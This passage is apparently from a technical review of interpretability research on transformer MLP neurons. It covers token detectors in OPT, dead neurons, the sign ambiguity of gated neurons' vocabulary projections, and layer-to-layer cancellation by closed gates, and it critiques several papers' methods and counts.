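Because kurtosis ignores sign, ROTATE finds both channels that promote a set of tokens and channels that suppress one, and Avrahamy and colleagues use the sign of the skew to tell them apart. In neuron 6528 of Gemma's layer 18, they describe one output channel as suppressing words about riding, another as promoting words about parents and a third as suppressing words about mechanics. Calling the whole neuron either a prediction neuron or a suppression neuron would leave out at least one of these sets.

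Separating channels by sign also improved the descriptions. For the input weights that determine whether an activation is positive or negative, Avrahamy and colleagues compared descriptions based on channels of one sign with descriptions based on all channels. In a trial on 20 neurons, the one-sign descriptions won 78.3% of their comparisons for positive activations and 57.5% for negative ones, while the all-channel descriptions won 35.0% and 37.5%. However, Avrahamy and colleagues don't report the output-weight test separately for promoting and suppressing channels, so it is unclear whether the method describes lowered tokens as well as it describes raised ones.

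### What a neuron writes and what makes it fire

The terms "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" usually describe the inputs a neuron responds to. Anthropic (2023) describes polysemantic neurons as ones that respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) likewise defines a concept as a property of the input. The kurtosis of a neuron's output weights concerns the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers, rather than the inputs it responds to.

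*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but its contribution to the output is one name. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

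Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Avrahamy and colleagues, by contrast, use a method called ROTATE to split each neuron's output weights into dozens of channels, and argue that a firing neuron promotes all of them together. The two studies read the weights with different tools, and many of ROTATE's later channels may be too weak to count as contributions in Shone and Dunlap's study. If Shone and Dunlap are right, neurons in general normally write one concept at a time, and a neuron with ordinary kurtosis may do so as well as one with extreme kurtosis.

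## Neurons that lower the token just read, and neurons that never fire

The neuron that adds "John" to the output fires in texts about two unrelated subjects, so researchers have to study its triggers and its projection separately. In other neurons the two are closely related, because the neuron fires on one particular word and its output weights lower that same word's logit. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found thousands of neurons that fire on a single word in OPT, a family of models from Meta, and most of them lower the word they fire on. They concluded that the models explicitly remove the token they have just read. They also found many neurons in early layers that never fire.

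### How to find a token detector

Voita and colleagues studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, which turns every negative number into zero, so a neuron either fires or contributes exactly nothing. They recorded which neurons fired on encyclopedia articles, forum posts, mathematics problems and code, using over 20 million tokens to look for dead neurons and over 5 million for their other analyses.

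A token detector fires if and only if the current token is one of a few, whatever came before it. Voita and colleagues found these neurons in three steps:

1. Keep each neuron for which five or fewer tokens account for at least 95% of its firings.
2. List the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Keep the neuron if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its firings.

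A neuron that fires on "school" only in news articles fails the test because "school" is not on the list. The counts exclude the start-of-text marker because many neurons fire mostly on it.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "school" with and without a capital letter. Each layer covers at most about 1,500 tokens, but these differ largely between layers, so all the layers together cover more than 10,000.

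### The "school" neuron and its neighbours

Voita and colleagues then projected the detectors' output weights onto the vocabulary and looked at both ends of the list. Three of their examples from the largest model are:

| Layer | Fires on variants of | Among the highest tokens | Among the lowest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | title | holder (0.08), sponsor (0.06) | title (−0.09), titles (−0.07) |
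| 5 | weather | patterns (0.11), conditions (0.10) | antry (−0.08), bart (−0.08), weather (−0.07) |
| 10 | school | girl (0.10), district (0.09) | School (−0.15), SCHOOL (−0.15), school (−0.13) |

The highest tokens are mostly plausible next words, as in "title holder", "weather patterns" and "school district". The seven lowest tokens of the "school" neuron are all variants of "school", but the two lowest tokens of the "weather" neuron are unrelated word fragments. A fourth neuron fires on "he", "him" and "himself", but its four lowest tokens are all variants of "his", which is not one of the tokens it detects. So the paper overstates the match in describing the lowest tokens in its examples as exactly the ones that trigger the neuron.

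The main result is that over 80% of all the detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens that trigger them, although those tokens are not always at the very bottom of the list.

If the signs were random, about half of the detectors would have this property, and with thousands of detectors, 80% is too high to be due to chance. But half may be the wrong baseline, because the sign of a projection value depends on an arbitrary zero point, and the paper doesn't mention centering the unembedding matrix. If the token vectors in OPT share a common component, a neuron that points away from it has negative values for most of the vocabulary, including its own triggers. The rank of each trigger among all of the neuron's projection values would be a safer measure than the sign.

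### From a negative value to explicit removal

Before this study, the usual assumption was that a model loses track of the current token gradually, as updates that help predict the next token pile up on top of it. Voita and colleagues argue that token detectors remove it directly. Their conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The neuron fires when the model has just read a certain token, and hardly ever otherwise.
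2. The neuron's output weights point away from that token's row in the unembedding matrix.
3. The same row is the direction in which the residual stream represents the token as current input.
4. The neuron writes strongly enough to cancel much of that representation.
5. Cancelling it removes the information from the stream.

The selection rule guarantees the premise about firing, and the 80% result supports the premise about output weights for most detectors. The other three premises need more evidence.

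OPT ties its input and output embeddings, so its vocabulary projections are as ambiguous as GPT-2's. A neuron that writes against the "school" row of the shared matrix both removes part of the input vector (erasure) and lowers the logit of "school" as the next token (output suppression). Either effect would be useful, because "school" rarely follows "school".

A two-dimensional toy model shows why tying matters. In the untied version, reading "school" puts (2, 0) into the stream, and the unembedding row for "school" is (0, 2). In the tied version, both vectors are (2, 0).

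| Embeddings | Neuron writes | Input vector remaining | Effect on the logit of "school" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | (−1.5, 0) | 25% | 0 |
| Untied | (0, −1.5) | 100% | −3 |
| Tied | (−1.5, 0) | 25% | −3 |

In the untied model, a neuron can erase a token's input vector without affecting its logit, or affect the logit without erasing the vector. In the tied model, erasing the input vector also lowers the logit, so we can't tell from the projection which effect the model depends on.

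Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices also gives a model a reason to suppress repetition. Elhage and colleagues point out that the path from the input embedding straight to the unembedding can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" from "Barack". With a tied matrix, this path adds $e_i\cdot e_j$ to the logit of token $j$ after token $i$, where $e$ is a token's row. This product is symmetric, so the path would raise "Barack" after "Obama" as much as it raises "Obama" after "Barack". For a repeated token the product is $\|e_i\|^2$, which is always positive and usually large. Something in the model has to counteract this bias toward repetition, and a neuron that fires on "school", lowers "school" and raises "district" would do so.

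The depth of these neurons is some evidence for erasure. The "school" neuron is in layer 10 of 64, so what it writes passes through more than fifty layers before the unembedding, whereas removing the input vector can affect the very next layer. However, what a layer writes stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it, so an early neuron can still affect the output.

In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied matrices with the separate input and output matrices of similar untied models. The tied matrices were more like the output matrices, because the training signal from the output dominates early in training. Early layers in tied models also contributed less effectively to the residual stream. The input vector in a tied model is therefore suited mainly to prediction, which could be a reason for early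 layers to replace it.

Gurnee and colleagues similarly propose that GPT-2 builds an "extended" embedding, with more detail than the original, using universal neurons that each respond to a single word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers, and some treat a word's capitalized and uncapitalized forms differently. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, likewise treats the first MLP layer's output for a token as the "effective embedding" by which later layers identify it. If OPT does the same, a neuron in layer 10 that writes against the token's original embedding may be removing something that later layers no longer use, while the token's identity remains encoded in another direction.

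Voita and colleagues report the direction in which the neurons write, but not how much of the input vector remains afterwards. Suppose a neuron's output weights have a cosine of −0.15 with the token's embedding. To cancel the embedding by itself, the neuron would have to write a vector about 6.7 times as long as the embedding (1/0.15), and nearly all of that vector would point in other directions. Several neurons that detect the same token could cancel the embedding while adding less in other directions, if their components in those directions partly cancelled.

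Completely cancelling the input vector might still leave information about the input token intact. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), which removed the token's embedding direction as a control in a different experiment, notes that this information can remain elsewhere in the residual stream.

### Neurons that write the opposite of what they read

The idea that models clear space in the residual stream is older than the OPT study. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues argued that space in the stream must be scarce, because a layer halfway through a 50-layer transformer typically has 100 times as many neurons before it as the stream has dimensions. They had seen hints that some neurons and attention heads do "memory management" by reading a direction and writing its negative, which in a neuron shows up as a strongly negative cosine similarity between its input and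 output weights. They cautioned that such a neuron might delete information only under certain conditions.

A ReLU neuron shows how a condition can work. Suppose its input weights are a vector $w$ of length 1, its output weights are $-w$ and its bias is $-\beta$. If the stream's component along $w$ is $c$ and exceeds $\beta$, the neuron fires with activation $c-\beta$ and leaves

$$c-(c-\beta)=\beta$$

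The neuron deletes every positive component along $w$ when $\beta=0$, but with a large $\beta$ it rarely acts and trims only unusually high values. Token detectors are highly conditional in this sense, since each acts only after a few particular tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues measured these cosines in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M and found an unexpectedly strong pattern in which almost all neurons that fire very often have input and output weights in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, and few are universal. They seem to be routinely clearing the stream, though Gurnee and colleagues list the pattern among the results they don't fully understand. The cosines go no lower than about −0.8, so even these neurons write something new as they erase. With weights of length 1 and a cosine of −0.8, each unit of activation subtracts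 0.8 along the direction the neuron reads and adds 0.6 at right angles to it.

These neurons differ from token detectors, which fire rarely. Gated models also have neurons whose output opposes the direction they read, which *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* calls depletion neurons. Comparing a neuron's input and output weights involves neither the embedding nor the unembedding matrix, so tying those matrices can't create the same ambiguity. Applying this comparison to OPT's token detectors would be an easy additional check on the claim that they erase what triggers them.

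### Measuring erasure while the model runs

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, observed erasure directly in a four-layer model with untied embeddings. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remains in the stream $x$ with the projection ratio

$$\frac{x\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains along its direction. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to that output.

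Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, just as a vocabulary projection multiplies a neuron's weights by it. In this model, the first head's apparent effect on the logits correlated at −0.70 with that of the heads that erased it. In one prompt, the first head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top" as the place to look in a cupboard. Replacing the head's input with unrelated text did not change this apparent contribution, so the head was not using the prompt to choose the word.

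An erasing component can therefore look as if it suppresses tokens when it is only cancelling an earlier write, even in a model with untied embeddings. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, and their erasing components were attention heads, so their result shows that this mistake is possible but not how common it is among neurons.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from larger models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the current and neighbouring tokens from the residual stream. The probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in early layers at the last token of a name or word made of several tokens, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces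 the separate parts of an expression like "Star Wars" with a representation of the whole.

This evidence supports the general idea of erasure and doesn't rely on a vocabulary projection. But it fits poorly with a mechanism that removes a token whenever the model reads it, since most tokens stayed readable. Either the Llama models differ from OPT, or a neuron can write against a token's embedding without making the token unreadable. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information was deleted, because it may have moved to a form the probe can't read.

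### An experiment to separate erasure from output suppression

The Pythia models would be a good place to repeat the OPT study because they have untied embeddings and ordinary neurons. Newer options include OLMo-2 and Qwen3-32B. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), both have untied embeddings, while Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 tie theirs.

The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Find the token detectors. Activation functions other than ReLU rarely give exact zeros, so this requires a cutoff for counting a neuron as active.
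2. Compare each detector's output weights with its trigger's input embedding and, separately, with its trigger's unembedding row. Use other tokens of similar frequency as a baseline.
3. Switch off all detectors for one token. Measure how much of its input embedding remains in later layers, how well a probe can read the token, and how likely the model is to repeat it.
4. Restore the detectors' writes along one path at a time, either straight to the unembedding or only to the later layers.

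If the neurons mainly erase input, their weights should point away from the input embedding, and restoring their writes to the later layers should account for most of the effect. If they mainly suppress output, the unembedding row and the direct path should matter more. Comparing the weights alone could be misleading, because Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding matrices share some dimensions and not others. A neuron that writes against a shared dimension would both erase input and suppress output.

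### Neurons that never fire

In some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on any of the 20 million tokens. These dead neurons appeared only in the first half of the network and were more common in larger models. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent simple patterns such as individual words, of which there are relatively few, so a large model has more neurons there than it needs. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. Unlike the others, it applies normalization after each attention and MLP block, so the placement of normalization may matter as much as model size.

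A neuron that does not fire in a sample of 20 million tokens might still respond to something very rare. A neuron that fires on average once in 6.7 million tokens has about a 5% chance of never firing in such a sample, if its firings are independent. OPT trained on 180 billion tokens, so the same neuron would have fired about 27,000 times during training. The sample also has to include the beginnings of texts, because Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few positions. These would look dead in a sample taken from the middle of documents.

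A dead neuron still has a vocabulary projection, and the top tokens in it may even form a coherent list. In a ReLU network, a neuron that doesn't fire receives no training signal, so its projection may be left over from its random starting weights or from an earlier stage of training when it was active. A search based only on weights could therefore return mostly neurons that do nothing in an early OPT layer.

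Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models, using five datasets. Their figures for the unquantized models show large differences:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | 21.51% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
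| Mistral-7B | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the models Singh and Sajjad studied, only OPT uses ReLU. For the others, they counted a neuron as dead if its value stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all the data. Such a neuron can still affect the residual stream if its output weights are large. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which have gated neurons, the recorded value seems to be only the gate, so a neuron counted as dead could have an activation well outside that range. For example, a gate value of 0.1 multiplied by a linear value of 20 gives an activation of 2.

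Gated neurons can die too, depending on how a model is trained. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined models trained with Muon, a recent algorithm for updating weights. Under Muon, a neuron with a weak training signal can keep receiving very small updates and never recover. In the 8.3-billion-parameter Rnj-1, they classified about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons as dead, nearly all in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the first layer's 8,192 neurons were dead. They counted a neuron as dead only if it had both a very weak training signal and activations below 5% of the layer's median, so these figures aren't comparable with those for OPT.

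To test for rare triggers, Dewulf and colleagues repeated the Rnj-1 count on two collections of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. More than 99% of the dead neurons were the same each time, so it is unlikely that most of them specialize in one of these kinds of text.

A neuron that rarely fires can still be useful. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty on neuron activity. On average, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer fired on a given token, yet the model performed about as well as one trained without the penalty. The vocabulary projection of one of these neurons describes an effect that is absent from nearly all text.

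To know whether a negative projection matters, a researcher also needs to record how often the neuron fires, on which tokens and how strongly.

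## Why the sign of the weights is not the sign of the effect

A neuron adds its vocabulary projection, multiplied by its activation, to the logits, so a negative activation reverses the sign of its effect on every token. The five-token toy neuron had a projection value of −5 for "1984", and an activation of 0.5 cut that token's probability from 32% to 6%. With an activation of −0.5, the same weights would raise the probability from 32% to 59%. A researcher who saw only the weights would call this a suppression neuron in both cases.

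### From ReLU to gated neurons

ReLU never gives a negative value, and the GELU function of GPT-2 and Pythia never goes below about −0.17. Swish, also called SiLU, goes slightly lower:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Swish reaches its minimum of −0.28 at $t=-1.28$ and then rises back towards zero as $t$ decreases further, reaching −0.03 at $t=-5$. Negative activations in an ungated model are therefore small. GPT-2 uses GELU, whose minimum is −0.17, so a neuron with a projection value of −5 for some token can lower that token's logit a great deal but can raise it by at most 0.85.

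Gated neurons, which Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Gemma and Mistral all use, don't have this limit. They have two sets of input weights, and their activation is a product:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(x_{gate})\cdot x_{in}, \qquad x_{gate} = w_{gate}\cdot x, \qquad x_{in} = w_{in}\cdot x$$

Here $x$ is the normalized residual stream, and the neuron adds $a\,w_{out}$ to the stream. (Gemma uses GELU in place of Swish.) The gate is open when $x_{gate}$ is positive and closed when it is not. Nothing limits the linear input $x_{in}$ in either direction, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Suppose the neuron's projection is strongly negative for a group of year tokens:

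| Gate | Linear input | Activation | Effect on the logits of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Positive | Positive | Lowers them |
| Open | Negative | Negative | Raises them |
| Closed | Positive | Negative, usually small | Raises them |
| Closed | Negative | Positive, usually small | Lowers them |

A closed gate usually gives a small activation because Swish is never below −0.28. But with a linear input of 20, the activation can be as low as −5.6.

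### The same neuron with either sign

Reversing the signs of both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ leaves a gated neuron's output unchanged:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(-w_{in}\cdot x)\,(-w_{out}) = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)\,w_{out}$$

This flip leaves the model's predictions exactly the same but reverses the neuron's projection. The lowest tokens become the highest and the skew changes sign, so a suppression neuron is now classified as a prediction neuron. The sign of a gated neuron's projection is therefore a convention unless the sign of the activation is also specified.

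Ungated neurons don't have this symmetry. Flipping the signs of both the input and output weights of a ReLU neuron makes it fire on the opposite inputs. The signs of the projections are therefore meaningful in GPT-2, Pythia and OPT in a way they aren't in Llama.

The symmetry also affects the counts of prediction and suppression neurons. Training normally starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, and common optimizers such as Adam treat the two signs alike, so a gated neuron is equally likely to end up in either version. Sorting the high-kurtosis neurons of a gated layer by skew alone should therefore give about as many prediction neurons as suppression neurons at every depth. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found more suppression neurons than prediction neurons in the last layers of a set of models that includes Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. If the excess also appears in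 the gated models alone, something other than the raw skew must have produced it, such as a correction for the usual sign of the activation.

The neuron that adds "John" to the output in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has output weights that point away from "John". According to Shone and Dunlap, all of its activations with an open gate are negative, so it adds the reverse of its output weights to the residual stream. A researcher who found "John" at the bottom of the projected list would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses the name.

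### The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B

Two papers by the same researchers appear to contradict each other about neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* reports that the neuron's output weights point strongly away from "again". *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool that shows example texts for gated neurons, says they point towards it.

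The flip explains the difference. The left column below comes from the earlier paper. The right column shows the cosines predicted from the flip and the activations given in *GLUScope*.

| | $w_{out}$ away from "again" | $w_{out}$ towards "again" |
|---|---|---|
| $\cos(w_{gate}, w_{in})$ | −0.72 | 0.72 |
| $\cos(w_{gate}, w_{out})$ | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| $\cos(w_{in}, w_{out})$ | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Strongest activation when "again" loses | 5.12 | −5.12 |
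| Strongest activation when "again" gains | −3.48 | 3.48 |

*GLUScope* doesn't list the cosines, but it describes the gate weights and linear input weights as similar and both pointing away from "again", which matches the predicted signs. The two strongest activations have the same sizes as in the earlier paper but opposite signs. The text behind the weaker one is recognizably the same, with the neuron firing on "door" just before "often". *GLUScope* mentions preprocessing the weights, which is probably where the signs flipped. The earlier paper reports many positive activations where mostly negative ones were expected, and the later paper reports the reverse.

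Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on about 20 million tokens and counted how often each of the four sign combinations occurred. In *GLUScope*'s version of the weights, the gate was positive and the linear input negative 67.7% of the time, which makes the activation negative and lowers the logit of "again". Both were negative 17.34% of the time, which makes the activation positive and raises the logit. The other two combinations, only one of which raises it, make up the remaining 15%. The neuron therefore raises the logit of "again" on between 17% and 32% of tokens and lowers it on the rest.

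From the weights alone, we would expect a very different result. If the inputs pointed in all directions equally often, two weight vectors at an angle $\theta$ would give values of the same sign with probability $1-\theta/\pi$. A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees, so the two values would have the same sign 75% of the time. The combination that actually occurs 67.7% of the time would occur only 12% of the time. Real residual streams don't point in all directions equally often, and for this neuron that reverses the usual sign.

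The contexts also differ by sign combination. When the gate is open and the linear input is negative, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The earlier paper suggests that the neuron keeps the similar word "again" from competing with these. When both values are negative, "again" is often a correct or at least plausible next word, for instance after "once". These activations never exceed 1.58 because the gate is closed, but reaching that value still requires a linear input of at least 5.7 in magnitude, so they aren't rounding noise.

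A tool that lists only the strongest positive and negative activations would miss the "once again" cases. The strongest activations that raise "again" occur when the gate is open, on words like "door" and on the end of "volcanoes", and Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in them. They propose that the stream sometimes points away from "again" for unrelated reasons and that the neuron corrects this. This is plausible but hard to test from a handful of texts.

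### Counting the types in OLMo-7B

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* also counts 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons and 1,000 partition neurons in OLMo-7B, together less than 1% of the model's 352,256 neurons.

The totals depend heavily on the cutoffs. The researchers decided in advance to have 1,000 partition neurons, which corresponds to a variance of at least 0.0007 in the cosine similarities, so that number is not a finding. They then set the excess kurtosis cutoff at 231 to keep the other types separate. An idealized neuron that lowers one group of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged passes this cutoff only if the group makes up less than about 0.43% of the vocabulary, or around 210 tokens out of 50,000. If it lowered 350 year tokens, its excess kurtosis would be 138 and it wouldn't count.

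The division into 1,319 and 410 needs a way to guess the usual sign of each neuron's activation. The paper uses the sign of

$$\cos(w_{in}, w_{gate})\cdot \mathrm{skew}$$

and calls the neuron a prediction neuron if the product is positive. If the two sets of input weights point in similar directions, $x_{gate}$ and $x_{in}$ should usually have the same sign, so that an open gate gives a positive activation. The rule gives the same answer for both versions of a neuron, since the flip reverses both factors. That makes it better than using the skew alone, but the authors themselves call the cosine "not very trustworthy" as a guide to the usual sign.

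Their own case studies support this doubt. The paper describes six neurons in detail, and the rule can be compared with what each neuron does at its strongest recorded activation:

| Neuron | Tokens affected | Type according to the rule | Effect at the strongest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | Prediction | Raises |
| 28.9766 | well | Prediction | Raises |
| 29.10900 | these | Prediction | Raises |
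| 30.10972 | when | Prediction | Raises |
| 31.9634 | again | Prediction | Lowers |
| 29.4180 | there | Suppression | Raises |

The rule fails for two of the six neurons. It counts the "again" neuron as a prediction neuron, although it lowers "again" on at least two thirds of tokens. The researchers picked the "there" neuron as the clearest suppression neuron of its class, but its strongest activation (14.4, against −2.3 in the other direction) comes just before the word "there", where it promotes the word. An error rate for all 1,729 neurons can't be estimated from six chosen for their high kurtosis, but there is little reason to trust the figure of 410.

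The "there" neuron also shows why the rule can fail. The cosine between its two sets of input weights is −0.03, so $x_{gate}$ and $x_{in}$ would agree in sign for 49% of inputs in random directions. The rule depends on this tiny imbalance, but both sets of weights actually respond to contexts where a place word is likely, such as "here or". The paper calls this "double checking". Perpendicular weights can respond to the same input. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so an input in that direction makes both values positive. Most gated neurons have nearly perpendicular input weights, so the rule often relies on a cosine close to zero.

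### Enrichment and depletion neurons

The flip does not change the cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$, because both vectors change sign. This cosine measures whether a neuron writes in the direction it reads. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* bases its main classification on it, with cutoffs at ±0.5. Enrichment neurons detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, while depletion neurons remove some of the direction they detect. The paper adds the word "conditional" if the gate weights point in a different direction, so that the gate controls when the neuron acts but does not read the direction the neuron changes.

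Suppose $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ both have length 1 and a cosine of $\rho$. If the stream has a component $c$ along $w_{in}$, and $s$ is the gate's value after Swish, the neuron adds $s\,c\,w_{out}$. Ignoring normalization, the component becomes

$$c\,(1+s\rho)$$

With an open gate ($s=2$) and $\rho=0.6$, the component grows to 2.2 times its size, whether it is positive or negative. With the gate at its lowest value ($s=-0.28$), the same enrichment neuron shrinks the component to 0.83 of its size. So the cosine doesn't depend on the convention, but a closed gate still reverses the effect that the cosine suggests.

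Depletion differs from suppression, although the two are easy to confuse. A depletion neuron counteracts whatever it reads from the residual stream, so it can raise a token's logit when the stream has a negative component along that token's direction. Of the 847 OLMo depletion neurons without the "conditional" label, the sign rule classifies 187 as prediction neurons and none as suppression neurons.

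In all twelve gated models, the median cosine shifts from neurons writing along their input in early layers to writing against it in late ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write clearly along or against a direction they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of them are conditional enrichment neurons. OLMo-7B has about 121,700 conditional enrichment neurons and 12,400 conditional depletion neurons. Its depletion neurons of either kind are mostly in later layers.

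GPT-2 and OPT seem to show the reverse. In GPT-2, the neurons that write against the direction they read are mostly in early layers. In OPT, token detectors in early layers also suppress the tokens that activate them. The paper concludes that gated models have a quite different internal structure from older ones.

The difference may be smaller than the weights suggest. In an example analysis of *GLUScope* data, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's cosine and how often its gate is open. Neurons that look like enrichment neurons therefore tend to have closed gates, and they weaken what they read when the gate is closed.

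Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measure the effect on real inputs instead of relying on the weights. They trained small language models with ordinary GELU neurons and found that 83% of the neurons in the 405-million-parameter models write against what they read, compared with half before training. The weights alone give the right sign in these models, but they can give the wrong one in gated models, because a neuron whose gate is usually closed has a negative gate value on average. So a gated model's early layers could be full of neurons that oppose their input in practice, as many of GPT-2's do, even though their weights classify them as enriching.

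Flipping only the output weights does change a model, unlike flipping both. When Oh and colleagues did this to the neurons that oppose their input, the predictions shifted towards common tokens. They also found that most neurons influence the output through later layers and that only a few, mainly in the last layers, affect the logits directly. So for most neurons, the direct effect that the vocabulary projection describes matters little, whatever its sign.

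### What closed gates do to the previous layer's output

A neuron with a closed gate contributes little, but most gates in a typical layer are closed. This matters for the idea that late suppression corrects excesses from earlier layers. In the models where Patrawala and colleagues found adjacent layers counteracting each other, the two layers' contributions have an average cosine of about −0.2, with values as low as −0.4, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. They explain this as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones. If so, the tokens that a layer pushes down would be candidates that the previous layer had added.

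*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) tested this in ten gated models. They replaced the previous layer's contribution to a layer's input with another vector of the same length and measured how strongly the layer wrote against the replacement. Under propose-and-reject, a layer should oppose a meaningless vector much less than a real contribution. In the six models with clear cancellation, however, layers opposed random vectors 55% to 70% as strongly as the real contribution. For random vectors that resembled the previous layer's usual output, the figure was 88% to 102%. Layers also opposed the parts of a contribution that improved the prediction about as strongly as the parts that made it worse.

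Most of this opposition comes from neurons with closed gates whose output weights point along their input weights. In the formula above, $s$ is negative and $\rho$ is positive for these neurons, so each one slightly shrinks whatever it reads, and the small effects add up over thousands of neurons. In the models tested, 62% to 83% of gates were closed on a typical token. Neurons with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of the opposition. Figures above 100% mean that neurons with open gates partly offset it.

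When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the closed gates of one layer to exactly zero, the cosine between that layer's contribution and the previous one rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.22 to +0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. They also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of Swish. The cancellation disappeared and did not come back, while a control model that kept the negative part still had a cosine of −0.17.

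Dam and Gopalakrishnan specified in advance what result would refute their claim that the cancellation is mostly generic. Three models with weak cancellation produced that result, although two did so only narrowly. Closed gates also can't be the only source of opposition, because the share of middle-layer neurons in OLMo-1B that oppose their input falls only from 97% to 63% when the negative gate values are scaled away.

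Still, the experiments give good reason not to treat one layer's push against another's output as evidence that the layer is suppressing particular tokens. Three models were only slightly selective, opposing tokens that didn't fit the context 1.04 to 1.14 times as strongly as tokens that did. The tests covered layers from about an eighth to five eighths of the way through each network, so they don't settle what happens in the final layers, where suppression neurons are most common. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also cite a 2026 paper by Gerstner and colleagues, *Weakening Neurons*, which found that neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights have a strong effect when their gate values are negative, so closed gates matter for both kinds of neuron.

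### Small negative values that a model needs

Removing the negative part of Swish raised the retrained models' loss by 0.17 nats in Qwen and 0.34 in Llama, which multiplies their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 1.2 and 1.4. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that a small group of neurons depends especially heavily on these negative values. A pre-activation is the input to the activation function, which is $x_{gate}$ in a gated model.

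Kong and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations differed most from a Gaussian distribution. They set these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero, leaving the positive ones and all weights unchanged. Doing this to 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5%. Doing the same to random neurons had a much smaller effect.

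The damage was mainly grammatical. As a comparison group, the researchers changed enough of the most Gaussian neurons in the same way to raise perplexity equally, which took 40% of the neurons in Llama. Only changing the 1% group caused large drops on tests that ask a model to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. On eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge, Llama's error rate rose by about 4 percentage points with the 1% group and 11 with the comparison group. The results for Mistral and Qwen were broadly similar.

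This experiment shows that models use the negative side of the gate, but it doesn't connect this to a vocabulary projection. Setting a negative gate to zero removes a positive or negative activation, depending on the sign of the linear input, so the result doesn't show which tokens the neurons raised or lowered. Kong and colleagues also found the strongest effects in early layers, where a projection is least reliable.

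### Describing each sign separately

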